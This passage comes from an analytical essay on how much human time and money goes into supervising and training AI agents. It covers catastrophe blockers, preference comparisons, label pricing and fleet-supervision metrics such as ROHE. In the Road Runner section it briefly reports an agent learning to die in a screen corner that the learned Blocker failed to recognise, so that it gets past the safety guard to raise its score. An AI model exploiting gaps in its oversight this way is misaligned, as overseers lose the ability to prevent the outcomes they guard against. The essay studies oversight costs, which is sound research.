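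*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a way to look for fading attention without planting test cases. If people spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped thinking critically. Or they may just have learned to recognise safe commands, so the pattern is better treated as a warning sign than as a measurement.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users. One explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something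 looks wrong, which is closer to human-gated supervision. They may also be attempting harder tasks.

Neither figure shows how much attention these users were paying. Someone who turns off approvals and watches every step has an attention demand of 1, while someone who turns them off and goes to lunch has a demand close to 0, yet both would record no approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours per week with the tool, but that total doesn't separate time spent reading its work from time spent waiting or doing something else.

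## Labelling time: from a number of labels to hours and money

Labelling is easier to time than watching, because every judgement leaves a record. Papers usually report how many labels a method used, and the hours follow from a simple product:

labelling time = number of labels × average time per label

The average time per label is the harder factor to estimate. Published values range from a tenth of a second to three minutes, so a method that needs few labels can still take more of a person's time than one that needs many.

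### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) calculated this product for a person who guards an agent against disasters while it learns. Their agents played three Atari video games. Nothing in these games is dangerous, so the researchers defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

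Training had three phases:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game. For every action the agent proposes, the person either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. A blocked action also earns the agent a penalty.
2. The software has stored each state and proposed action, labelled as blocked or not. A program uses these labels to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, the game returns to full speed, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never stops guarding it.

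Two of the researchers did the watching, which took 4 to 4.5 hours. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents then learned to play well without any catastrophes, whereas unguarded agents had more than 10,000 in each game. The guard was only partly successful in Road Runner, where deaths fell from one per 200 frames without it to one per 10,000 with it.

The person's total time is C = t × N, where t is the average time to process one observation and N is the number of observations. The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic examples, N_cat, and the person has to sit through many safe observations to collect them. If there are ρ observations for every catastrophic one, then N = ρ × N_cat and

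C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

This formula includes the time spent watching, which intervention counts leave out. The person blocked only 120 of about 20,000 actions, an intervention fraction of 0.6%, but each action they let through also took 0.8 seconds of their time.

### Why a faster learner can cost more

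Of the three factors, ρ can vary the most because it depends on how the agent behaves. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that already did this, collecting 120 examples to teach a classifier one very simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. Saunders and colleagues give this as 110 days, which assumes work around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take about 330 working days.

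An agent that learns quickly can take more human time to supervise, even though researchers normally want agents that learn from little data. Suppose a person needs 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and the agent attempts one every 166 frames until it learns to avoid them after 10,000 frames. By then, the person has worked for 2.2 hours and collected about 60 examples. If the agent now attempts a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting the other 60 will take 56 days of continuous watching. An agent that took 20,000 frames to learn would have supplied all 120 in about 4.4 hours.

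Quick learning can also save time if the catastrophes are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and agents of that period might have needed 100 million frames to find them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. An agent that explored faster would reduce this time. The person therefore spends the least time overseeing an agent that finds the dangers quickly but is slow to learn to avoid them.

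Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, and software that calls the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory. Both have drawbacks. Each attempted catastrophe is another chance for the person to miss one, and someone who misses 1% of them would let about one through in 120 attempts. Software that decides when to call the person must never fail to detect a new kind of danger.

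The labels can also serve more than one agent. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to agents with different designs, including one they had trained to seek the bottom of the screen. If the 4.4 hours of labelling are divided among ten agents, the labelling time is less than half an hour per agent.

### Twenty minutes of correction in Road Runner

The hours in the formula don't reflect how accurate the labels are. In Road Runner, agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the others, so the Blocker presumably did not recognise the danger.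 The death rate rose almost to that of an unguarded agent.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. This added about 7% to the labelling time and cut the average death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The number of labelled frames stayed the same, so a paper that reported only the number of labels would leave out this extra work.

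The 20 minutes may leave out some of the work. Studying each frame for 0.8 seconds, as before, would have taken 4.4 hours, so the researchers must have skimmed most of them. They also had to watch videos of the agent to find out what had gone wrong. This is also a single case, and another 20 minutes of correction might achieve much less, because whether an agent finds a gap in the Blocker's training depends partly on chance.

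### Labels that take a tenth of a second

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the same formula to a later system in *Look Before You Leap*. Their agents controlled a sliding puck, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged walker, and had to avoid obstacles or boundaries. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, one eighth of the time a label took in Pong.

The labels were faster to give because the person had less to work out. In the Atari games, the person had to recognise that an action was about to cause a catastrophe. Xu and colleagues' system uses a learned model of the task to predict the next several steps, so the person only has to mark whether the agent has reached the obstacle.

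The oversight phase lasted about 3 hours for the puck and the arm and about 5 hours for the walker. Taken together, these tasks took no less time than Pong. At 0.1 seconds per label, 3 hours is 108,000 labels and 5 hours is 180,000, compared with about 20,000 in Pong, so the time saved on each label was used to collect more labels.

A tenth of a second, the lower limit that Saunders and colleagues assume for human speed, is also too short for a separate decision about each state. More likely, the person watched a continuous stream and reacted when something changed, so the software recorded many "safe" labels for each conscious judgement. Labelling success images for HIL-SERL is similar. An operator who collects 1,200 images in five minutes averages 0.25 seconds per image because the camera keeps recording while they steer.

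Xu and colleagues also kept ρ low on purpose. They hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent during the oversight phase, so it did not quickly learn to avoid the obstacle, and they sometimes started it near the obstacle. Both steps are easy in a simulator, but starting a real robot next to the obstacle means more collisions if the person reacts too late.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

Comparing clips asks for a different kind of judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents with no reward function except the one a program inferred from people's choices. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or said they could not compare them. The program fitted a reward function r̂ so that

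P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise r̂, and new clips of its behaviour went back to the person.

Most of the labellers were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query, and the experiments with human feedback required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

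| Task | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard simulated robot tasks | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes, at 3 to 5 seconds each |
| Atari games | 5,500 | About 5 hours, or 3.3 seconds each |
| Backflips by a one-legged simulated robot | 900 | Under an hour |
| Half-Cheetah moving forward on one leg | 800 | Under an hour |

With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots usually did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and the agent never passed the first level of Qbert.

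These were the first results to show that a few hours of comparisons could train agents of that complexity. The alternative is to have a programmer write the reward function, which took two hours for the backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. The comparisons took less than half as long and require no programming skill, although the researchers did them themselves for this task.

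Human comparisons were also less useful than comparisons from a program that knew the true reward. On most of the Atari games, they worked about as well as the same number of the program's comparisons or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer. In those cases, 5,500 human comparisons were as useful as 3,300 from the program, so roughly two of the five hours were lost. Christiano and colleagues suggest errors, disagreement between contractors and bursts of labelling as possible reasons. Experiments with a simulated teacher that is always right would not measure this loss.

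### Why a number of queries is not a time

Many papers on learning from preferences compare methods by the number of queries. This is a fair measure of human time only if every query takes equally long, and query times can differ for several reasons.

Clips differ in length. Christiano and colleagues found that people need some time just to understand the situation in a short clip, while for longer clips the judging time grows roughly in line with the length. As an invented example, suppose any comparison takes at least 3 seconds, and a comparison of longer clips takes twice the length of one clip. Then 700 comparisons take:

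| Length of each clip | Time per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Longer clips gave the program more information per clip but less per frame. A method with 6-second clips could therefore need fewer queries and still use more of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time had started to grow with length. In the example, that would be 1.5 seconds. Shorter clips would take the same 3 seconds to judge but give the program less information.

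The number of labels can increase much faster than the time people spend labelling. Some earlier methods asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Christiano and colleagues report collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons as those methods did, using less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

Some queries are also harder than others. Short clips of Qbert could be confusing, which may be why human feedback failed there. Software that chooses its queries can pick harder ones. Christiano and colleagues sent people the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, because those answers should be the most informative. But these pairs may also be hard for a person to judge, for example because the two clips are almost equally good. If chosen queries take 6 seconds and random ones take 3, choosing saves labelling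 time only if it cuts the number of queries by more than half. In some of the team's tasks, chosen queries worked worse than the same number of random ones.

When a person said that two clips could not be compared, the program left the pair out of its data, so the time spent watching them produced no label. If 10% of pairs end this way, 700 usable comparisons require about 778 queries.

Researchers can easily fix this by having the labelling software record when each pair appears and when the person answers, then reporting the total time, including time spent on discarded pairs. They also need a rule for breaks, since a ten-minute gap before an answer probably isn't ten minutes of thought. But time that a contractor has to spend at the screen waiting for the agent to produce new clips still counts as work.

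### Ranking clusters in the same labelling time

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) plotted its results against human time from the start. Its method, CLRVis, shows a person 2,000 states at once as dots on a map, with similar states close together. Hovering over a dot shows a picture of the state. The person draws loops around groups of states that look about equally good and ranks the groups from worst to best.

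One ranking provides a large number of comparisons, because every state in a higher group counts as better than every state in a lower one. With M groups of S states each, there are

M(M − 1)/2 × S²

comparisons. Five groups of 40 states would give 16,000. Most of these tell the program nearly the same thing, so it doesn't learn 16,000 times as much as from one comparison. Some are also wrong, because a group can contain a few states that belong elsewhere.

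The researchers compared CLRVis with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that used pairs of single states instead of clips. A person timed several rounds of cluster ranking, from when the map appeared to when they submitted the order. For the comparison at equal labelling time, the researchers gave the other method as many pairs as a person could judge in that time, at 3 seconds per pair. If a ranking took 150 seconds, the other method would get 50 pairs.

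CLRVis did much better in the same labelling time on two of three simulated tasks, moving an arm to a point (Reacher) and making the Half-Cheetah stand on its head. On the third, curling a swimmer into a horseshoe, both methods reached the best possible result. In a longer experiment, the researchers measured how long CLRVis took to match the best result of pairwise comparison:

| Task | Pairwise comparison | CLRVis | Ratio |
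|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 seconds (56 minutes) | 1,330 seconds (22 minutes) | 2.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,489 seconds (3 hours 28 minutes) | 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) | 6.9 |

These ratios depend on the figure of 3 seconds per pair, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure but took from the lower end of Christiano and colleagues' range for clips. At that pace, pairwise comparison used about 1,115 pairs on Reacher and 4,163 on Half-Cheetah. CLRVis would lose its advantage if people could judge a pair of still images in less than 1.2 seconds on Reacher or 0.43 seconds on Half-Cheetah. The Half-Cheetah result is fairly secure, because few people could make two judgements a second for half an hour, but the Reacher result is less certain.

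The simulated person who judged pairs never made a mistake, whereas the one who ranked groups did, which favoured pairwise comparison. However, Zhang and colleagues' baseline may have been weaker than the original method because it compared single frames, which Christiano and colleagues had found much less useful than clips on simulated robot tasks. When real people ranked groups on Reacher and the swimmer task, the results were at least as good as with the simulated person. Zhang and colleagues did not test Half-Cheetah with real people because it would have taken too long.

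The method also suits only some goals. A still image can show that the Half-Cheetah is upright, but not that it is halfway through a backflip.

### Labelling single states or demonstrating the whole task

An expert can spend time either labelling the states a policy has visited, as in DAgger, or giving more demonstrations for behaviour cloning. The better use of that time depends on how long each kind of label takes and how much it improves the policy.

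In the peg-insertion task, a demonstration lasts about 90 timesteps. At two seconds per action, the pace of the people in the ThriftyDAgger user study, it takes three minutes and produces 90 state-action pairs. Labelling a visited state is probably slower, because the person has to understand a situation they did not create. If each label takes five seconds (an invented figure), three minutes yields only 36 labels. A label on a visited state is then worth the time only if it improves the policy at least as much as 2.5 demonstrated actions.

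The error bounds from Ross and colleagues, T²ε for behaviour cloning and uTε for training on visited states, give a rough idea of when it will. Here T is the episode length, ε the error rate and u the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. Suppose that in both cases the error rate falls in proportion to the number of labels n, so that ε = k/n for some constant k. To keep the extra cost below a limit J, behaviour cloning then needs kT²/J labels and training on visited states needs kuT/J. The first number is T/u times the second. Labelling visited states is therefore cheaper when

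(time per visited-state label) / (time per demonstrated action) < T/u

If T = 175 and a mistake sets the agent back by at most 5 timesteps (u = 5), T/u is 35. A label on a visited state could then take up to 35 times as long as a demonstrated action and still be the better use of the person's time. If a mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is 175 and T/u is 1, so demonstrations are the better use of time if labels are any slower. At the invented ratio of 2.5, the two are equally good uses of time when u is 70.

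This calculation compares worst cases. On an easy task, behaviour cloning may do far better than its bound, and then extra demonstrations are the better choice even when mistakes are easy to fix. Error rates also don't always fall in proportion to the number of labels. The formula is most useful for judging which kind of data to collect. It favours labels on visited states when tasks are long and mistakes are recoverable, and demonstrations when tasks are short or labelling is slow.

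Whether researchers count states or whole episodes also matters, because a method can take a long time per episode but only seconds per state. An expert who labels all 175 states of a failed run at 5 seconds each spends almost 15 minutes, nearly five times as long as a demonstration takes. Most of those labels add little, because neighbouring states look almost the same. Labelling five states from each of 35 runs takes the same time and covers many more situations.

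A team could combine the two by starting with demonstrations and switching to labelling visited states once the policy mostly stays on course, since labels on the states an untrained policy visits are largely wasted. The 30 demonstrations used in the peg task take about an hour and a half. The best time to switch depends on how long a label takes compared with a demonstrated action. If it takes only slightly longer, switching early is better, but if it takes ten times as long, it may be better to keep demonstrating until further demonstrations stop helping.

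### What a label costs in money

Christiano and colleagues used the US minimum wage to convert labelling time into money. They estimated that 5,000 clip comparisons take about 5 hours and cost about $36, or 0.7 cents per label. Renting the computer for the same Atari experiment cost about $25. Because the labels already cost about as much as the computing, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon stop being worthwhile.

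Labels for language models cost far more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compared training on human preferences with training on preferences from another language model, is the source of a widely used estimate. A person reads a text and two candidate summaries, 304 words in all, and picks the better summary. Google Cloud's labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so one label costs

304 × $0.11 / 50 ≈ $0.67

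This is about 92 times the price of a clip comparison, mostly because reading takes longer. At 240 words per minute, a typical reading speed for adults, 304 words take 76 seconds, or 21 times as long as a 3.6-second clip comparison. The other factor of 4.4 comes from the service's hourly rate, because $0.67 for 76 seconds is about $32 an hour, compared with $7.25 at the minimum wage. If people also need time to decide, the time difference is larger and the hourly rate is lower.

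Other published prices are similar, although they come from different calculations:

| Source | What the person judges | Price of a human label | Price of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Two short clips | $0.007 | Not given |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) | A text and two summaries | $0.67 | See below |
| *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) | One evaluation of about 3 minutes | $0.75 | About $0.05 |
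| *HRLAIF* (2024) | Two responses, with three annotators | ¥6.3 | See below |

The $0.75 in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) comes from an earlier study's time of 3 minutes and a wage of $15 an hour. The paper also mentions that OpenAI once employed people in Kenya for less than $2 an hour to label violent or inappropriate texts. At that wage, the same 3 minutes of work would cost less than 10 cents, so a method that looks cheap in dollars may only have used cheaper labour.

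The price in *HRLAIF* (2024) covers three people's judgements of each pair, so one judgement costs ¥2.1. A project that budgets for one annotator per pair but then uses three will pay three times as much for the same number of labels. For a prompt with nine responses to compare, *HRLAIF* puts human labelling at about ¥150 and labelling by a language model at ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, put the cost of a human label at $0.668. They use the same calculation as the 2023 figure, with the same 304 words and Google price, so their result does not independently confirm that figure. They calculate that a label from the language model GPT-4o costs about 1.4 cents, almost fifty times less.

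All these prices are from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to a budget for 2026. The calculation method is still useful, because the amount of reading largely determines the cost. If a person had to compare two transcripts of an AI agent's work, each 5,000 words long, each label would cost $22 at the rate of $0.11 per 50 words, and reading both transcripts would take about 42 minutes. Specialists who can judge such work would probably charge more.

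Cheaper labels are only a saving if they train an equally good model. Huang and colleagues tested a method called SER, in which people label part of the data and a reward model trained on those labels then labels the rest itself, keeping only the answers it is confident about. The results for one language model on a set of conversations were:

| Source of the first labels | Labelling cost per example | Accuracy of the reward model |
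|---|---|---|
| People, all of the data | $0.668 | 70.5% |
| People, 60% of the data, then SER | $0.402 | 71.8% |
| People, 15% of the data, then SER | $0.100 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, 15% of the data, then SER | $0.002 | 67.6% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model prefers the response that people preferred. Labelling 100,000 examples entirely by hand would cost about $67,000, while starting from GPT-4o's labels would cost about $200 and lower accuracy by about three percentage points. The one-point gap between the 60% version and full human labelling may well be due to chance.

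Even the three points may not matter much in the finished policy. In the summarisation experiments of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2% of the time. But human raters preferred the summaries from each of the two resulting policies about half the time. That comparison added the cost of human raters to the price of the labels, whether human or AI, because three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses.

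## Performance and effort in one number: ratios, budgets and prices

Training a reward model on cheaper labels can make it slightly less accurate, and neither the price nor the accuracy alone shows whether the saving is worthwhile. Researchers weigh performance against effort by dividing one by the other, by comparing performance under a fixed limit on effort, or by subtracting a penalty from performance for each piece of help.

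### Return on human effort

Companies such as Waymo and Amazon have remote operators who help when a robot gets stuck. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes fleets with ten or more robots per person. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a score for such fleets called return on human effort (ROHE).

The score can be built from two averages. If N robots collect a total reward R, each collects R/N on average. If M people spend H timesteps in total helping them, each person spends H/M on average. Dividing reward per robot by help per person gives

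(R/N) / (H/M) = (M/N) × (R/H)

H is zero if nobody helps, so Hoque and colleagues add 1 to it to avoid dividing by zero:

ROHE = (M/N) × R / (1 + H)

The paper writes this as an expected value, because training depends on chance:

E[ (M/N) × Σ r̄ₜ / (1 + Σ ‖ωₜ‖²) ]

Both sums run over all the timesteps in which the fleet operates. The robots' combined reward at timestep t is r̄ₜ. The allocation ωₜ is a grid with a row for each robot and a column for each person, with a 1 where that person is helping that robot and a 0 elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm ‖ωₜ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Since every entry is 0 or 1, it equals the number of people helping at that timestep, and adding it up over time gives H.

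The factor M/N is the same for every method on the same fleet, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it matters when teams differ in size. If ten more people join a team of ten and never help, R and H stay the same but the score doubles. H also leaves out time spent waiting for a request, and Hoque and colleagues assume people can switch between robots instantly. *IIFL* (2023) keeps ROHE as its objective but allows supervisors to differ in how they act, so a timestep of help from a beginner counts the same as one from an expert.

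### What the fleet experiments found

In the Fleet-DAgger simulations, 10 trained programs took the place of human supervisors for 100 robots. The robots had to run on two legs, walk on four, or turn a cube in a robot hand. A robot that fell over or dropped the cube could do nothing until a supervisor spent five timesteps resetting it. Each completed task earned a reward of 1.

The researchers' allocation method, C.U.R., sends help first to robots that need a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar states, then to those that seem likely to fail soon. For an initial period, however, it leaves failed robots alone and has the supervisors steer others, because steering, unlike resetting, produces training data. The alternatives included allocating help at random, giving only resets, and fleet versions of earlier robot-gated methods such as ThriftyDAgger.

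Over 10,000 timesteps, C.U.R. had the highest ROHE on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Its lead was smaller on the hand task, where it also didn't train the best policy. When the researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 timesteps with resets but no steering, the C.U.R. policy completed about 6,030 tasks, compared with about 7,360 for the policy trained with randomly allocated help. The researchers had set the random method to use about as much human time as C.U.R., so the better policy probably hadn't needed more help to train.

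In a physical test, two people at a time supervised four robot arms that pushed a cube to a target. They steered the arms, which were in two laboratories about a kilometre apart, by keyboard over the internet. C.U.R. again had the highest ROHE, but only narrowly, and each method had just three trials of 250 timesteps. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a less reliable sign of which robots need help when the supervisors are human. People choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices may be uncertain even when any of those pushes would work.

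The score also leaves out preparation. The policy for the real arms first learned from 375 example pushes, and two people could give at most 500 timesteps of help in a trial. If people demonstrated the example pushes, H omits a large part of the human work.

A later method had a different way of choosing whom to help. When several robots are stuck in the same way, sending a person to each produces nearly the same training data several times over. Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, which they presented at a conference in November 2024, look for a group of robots whose difficulties together represent those of the whole fleet. In a post about the method, Oguzhan A. (2024) gives the value of helping a group X as

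f(X) = Σᵢ max cⱼMⱼᵢ, where the maximum is over the robots j in X

Here Mⱼᵢ is how much helping robot j would benefit robot i, and cⱼ is the reliability of robot j's network connection. If three robots are stuck on a ledge and one is stuck under a shelf, two helpers are more useful if one goes to each place than if both go to the ledge.

The program adds robots to the group one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value. It stops when it runs out of people or when the next robot would add less than a preset threshold. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In simulations with 100 robots and four tasks, including one test over a real 5G network, it raised ROHE by up to 3.37 times compared with earlier methods. That figure and Fleet-DAgger's 8.8 are both best cases against different alternatives, so they don't show which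 method is better.

### Why a fleet that does less can score higher

Suppose fleet A completes 100 tasks with 10 units of help, and fleet B completes 20 tasks with 1 unit. If the fleets and teams are the same size, M/N can be ignored. A scores 100/(10 + 1) = 9.1 and B scores 20/(1 + 1) = 10, so B scores higher although it completes only a fifth as many tasks. Without the added 1 in the denominator, B would lead by even more, 20 to 10, so the 1 doesn't cause this result.

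Hoque and colleagues saw this in their own results. On the hand task, a version of their method that considered only uncertainty had a much higher ROHE than the full version early in operation, although it completed very few tasks. They concluded that it must have asked for extremely little help at first, "resulting in erratic ratio calculations".

A recent experiment on a real robot shows a milder version of the problem. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use the name ROHE for a different ratio:

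ROHE = success rate with help available / (1 + share of episodes in which a person takes over)

Reward-DAgger requests help when a program that watches the camera images estimates that progress has fallen or stalled. On a task of taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, it scored 0.769 after two rounds of training, against 0.773 for an earlier method, Diff-DAgger. A run counted as a success if a person judged that the robot was still recoverable when it requested help. Each score comes from 20 test runs, and only one combination of successes and takeovers produces it. With Reward-DAgger, all 20 runs counted as successes and a person took over in 6. With Diff-DAgger, 17 counted as successes and a person took over in 2. Three more failures therefore affected the score about as much as four more takeovers.

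In this version, the denominator is always between 1 and 2. A robot that never gets help and succeeds half the time scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but needs a person in every episode. Li and colleagues' scores therefore can't be compared with those in Fleet-DAgger, where the denominator can grow without limit.

### Average and marginal return

Both versions of ROHE measure an average return, which is how much performance a team has had for its effort so far. To decide whether to give more help, the team needs the marginal return, which is how much extra performance the next unit of help would bring. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example of one fleet with different amounts of help:

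| Units of help | Tasks completed | Score: tasks / (1 + help) | Extra tasks per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.0 | |
| 5 | 70 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 110 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The score is highest with 5 units of help. But if a unit of help costs as much as four completed tasks are worth, the team should use 10 units, because each unit from 5 to 10 adds six tasks, but not 20, because each unit beyond 10 adds only one. A team that maximises the score stops as soon as another unit would add fewer tasks than the current score, regardless of what a task or an hour of someone's time is worth.

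The same conflict appears in the Fleet-DAgger simulations. Hoque and colleagues tried teams of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors with 100 robots. On the running and walking tasks, the team of 10 had the highest ROHE, although the larger teams completed more tasks. Since M/N is 2.5 times as large for 25 people as for 10, the team of 25 must have given more than 2.5 times as much help to score lower. Hoque and colleagues call the extra interventions superfluous. That may be right, since the teams of 25 and 50 achieved almost the same results, but a company that loses a lot of money on each failed task might still want 25 supervisors.

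### Fixing the workload

A defender of the ratio could reply that A and B should not be compared, because they did different amounts of work. If both fleets must complete 100 tasks, the one with the higher score needed less help. Setting a minimum performance also solves the problem in this example. If a fleet has to complete at least 80 tasks, B is excluded regardless of its score.

This is a good reply, but it makes the ratio less useful. With a fixed workload, ROHE ranks methods in the same order as H alone, so researchers could just report how much help each method needed. This is the same as reading an effort-performance curve at a fixed target. If only a minimum is set, the score can still depend on arbitrary choices.

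One of these is the unit of time. Hoque and colleagues measured human time in hundreds of timesteps. Because of the added 1, a different unit can reverse a ranking. If each unit of help in the example is 100 timesteps, the scores are:

| Unit of human time | Fleet A | Fleet B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 timestep | 100/1,001 = 0.10 | 20/101 = 0.20 | B |
| 100 timesteps | 100/11 = 9.1 | 20/2 = 10 | B |
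| 1,000 timesteps | 100/2 = 50 | 20/1.1 = 18.2 | A |

The effect is small when every method uses a lot of help, because the 1 is then negligible.

Doubling every reward also doubles the score, so scores from tasks with different rewards can't be compared. Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because extra human help raises the score even when it doesn't improve the result. Many tasks give a reward of −1 for every timestep until the robot finishes. If a fleet collects −100 with 10 units of help, its score is −100/11 = −9.1. With 50 units and the same result, its score rises to −100/51 = −2.0. Hoque and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a reward only for success.

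Finally, ROHE depends on how long the fleet operates. Suppose two fleets each complete 1,000 tasks a month. One needs 100 units of help in the first month and none afterwards, while the other needs 20 units every month. Their scores are 9.9 and 47.6 after one month, and 118.8 and 49.8 after a year. The ranking changes after five months, when both have used 100 units, so a trial shorter than that would favour the fleet that keeps needing help. Comparisons therefore need to fix the number of months as well as the number of tasks per month.

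### Setting a budget

Another approach is to limit the help and look for the best performance within the limit:

maximise R subject to H ≤ B

B is the budget. Researchers can compare finished methods this way, or they can build the budget into the training program, which must then ration its requests.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method that requests help when performance has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of timesteps. After each request, it has to wait before making another, and it can make at most B requests in all. Each request also lowers the agent's reward by c, so SPARQ combines a budget with a price.

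Muraleedharan and J H tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. A program answered the requests, and training lasted 50,000 timesteps.

| Method | Final success rate | Share of budget used | Return minus query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Requests at random times | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Requests at every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

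SPARQ matched the success rate of constant requests with half the help, but so did random requests, with slightly less help than SPARQ and a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being so easy that help was useful at almost any time. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks and point out that its requests were spread more evenly over training. The results can't confirm that it would do better, since they come from a single simulated task, and the researchers say a study with repeated runs is still needed.

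The budget hardly mattered, because on average no method used much more than a quarter of it. The price of c = 0.05 per request hardly mattered either, and constant requests gave the best return after costs. If the returns are per episode, as the request counts are, the price would have to be about 9, or 180 times as high, before SPARQ overtook constant requests.

The timing of human help can matter as much as the amount. In a test in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), a simulated arm learned to push blocks across a table into a goal area, using up a budget of 120 human demonstrations. One method used them all at the start, while the other decided before each episode whether to request a demonstration or let the arm try. Using them all at the start gave better results early in training, but deciding case by case led to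 a high success rate sooner, probably because the requests came for starting positions the arm hadn't yet mastered.

A budget has to limit whatever is scarce. ThriftyDAgger's budget, for example, limits requests but not steering time. Comparing methods on performance alone within a budget also ignores how much of the budget each one uses. If an operator's time is useful elsewhere, a method that performs as well with half the budget is better.

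### Putting a price on help

A price gives credit for every unit saved. The objective becomes

maximise R − cH

where c is the cost of a unit of help, in the same units as the reward. In the earlier example, fleet A is worth 100 − 10c and fleet B is worth 20 − c. A is better if c is below 80/9, or about 8.9 tasks per unit of help, and B is better if c is above it. This break-even price works like the cutoff latency between two methods, and it doesn't depend on the unit of time as long as the price is converted too.

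*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) points out that standard reinforcement learning has no term for the cost of obtaining rewards, even when people have to supply them by hand. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016) adds one. Its agent earns a reward for every action but sees the reward only if it makes a query, which has a cost c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query costs.

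The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. Its expected loss over n rounds, compared with always choosing the best option and never paying, is

E[ Σ (μ\* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

where μ\* is the average payoff of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see the reward and 0 if it doesn't.

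The best strategy is to pay for observations for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If paying isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round either, because the agent will know nothing new and will have fewer rounds left to use the information. Suppose, for example, that paying for 50 observations would improve the agent's choice by an average of 0.02 per round. With 10,000 rounds left, the information is worth about 200, which justifies a price of 2 per observation (100 in total) but not a price of 50 (2,500 in total). With only 1,000 rounds left, it is worth about 20, so even a price of 2 is too high.

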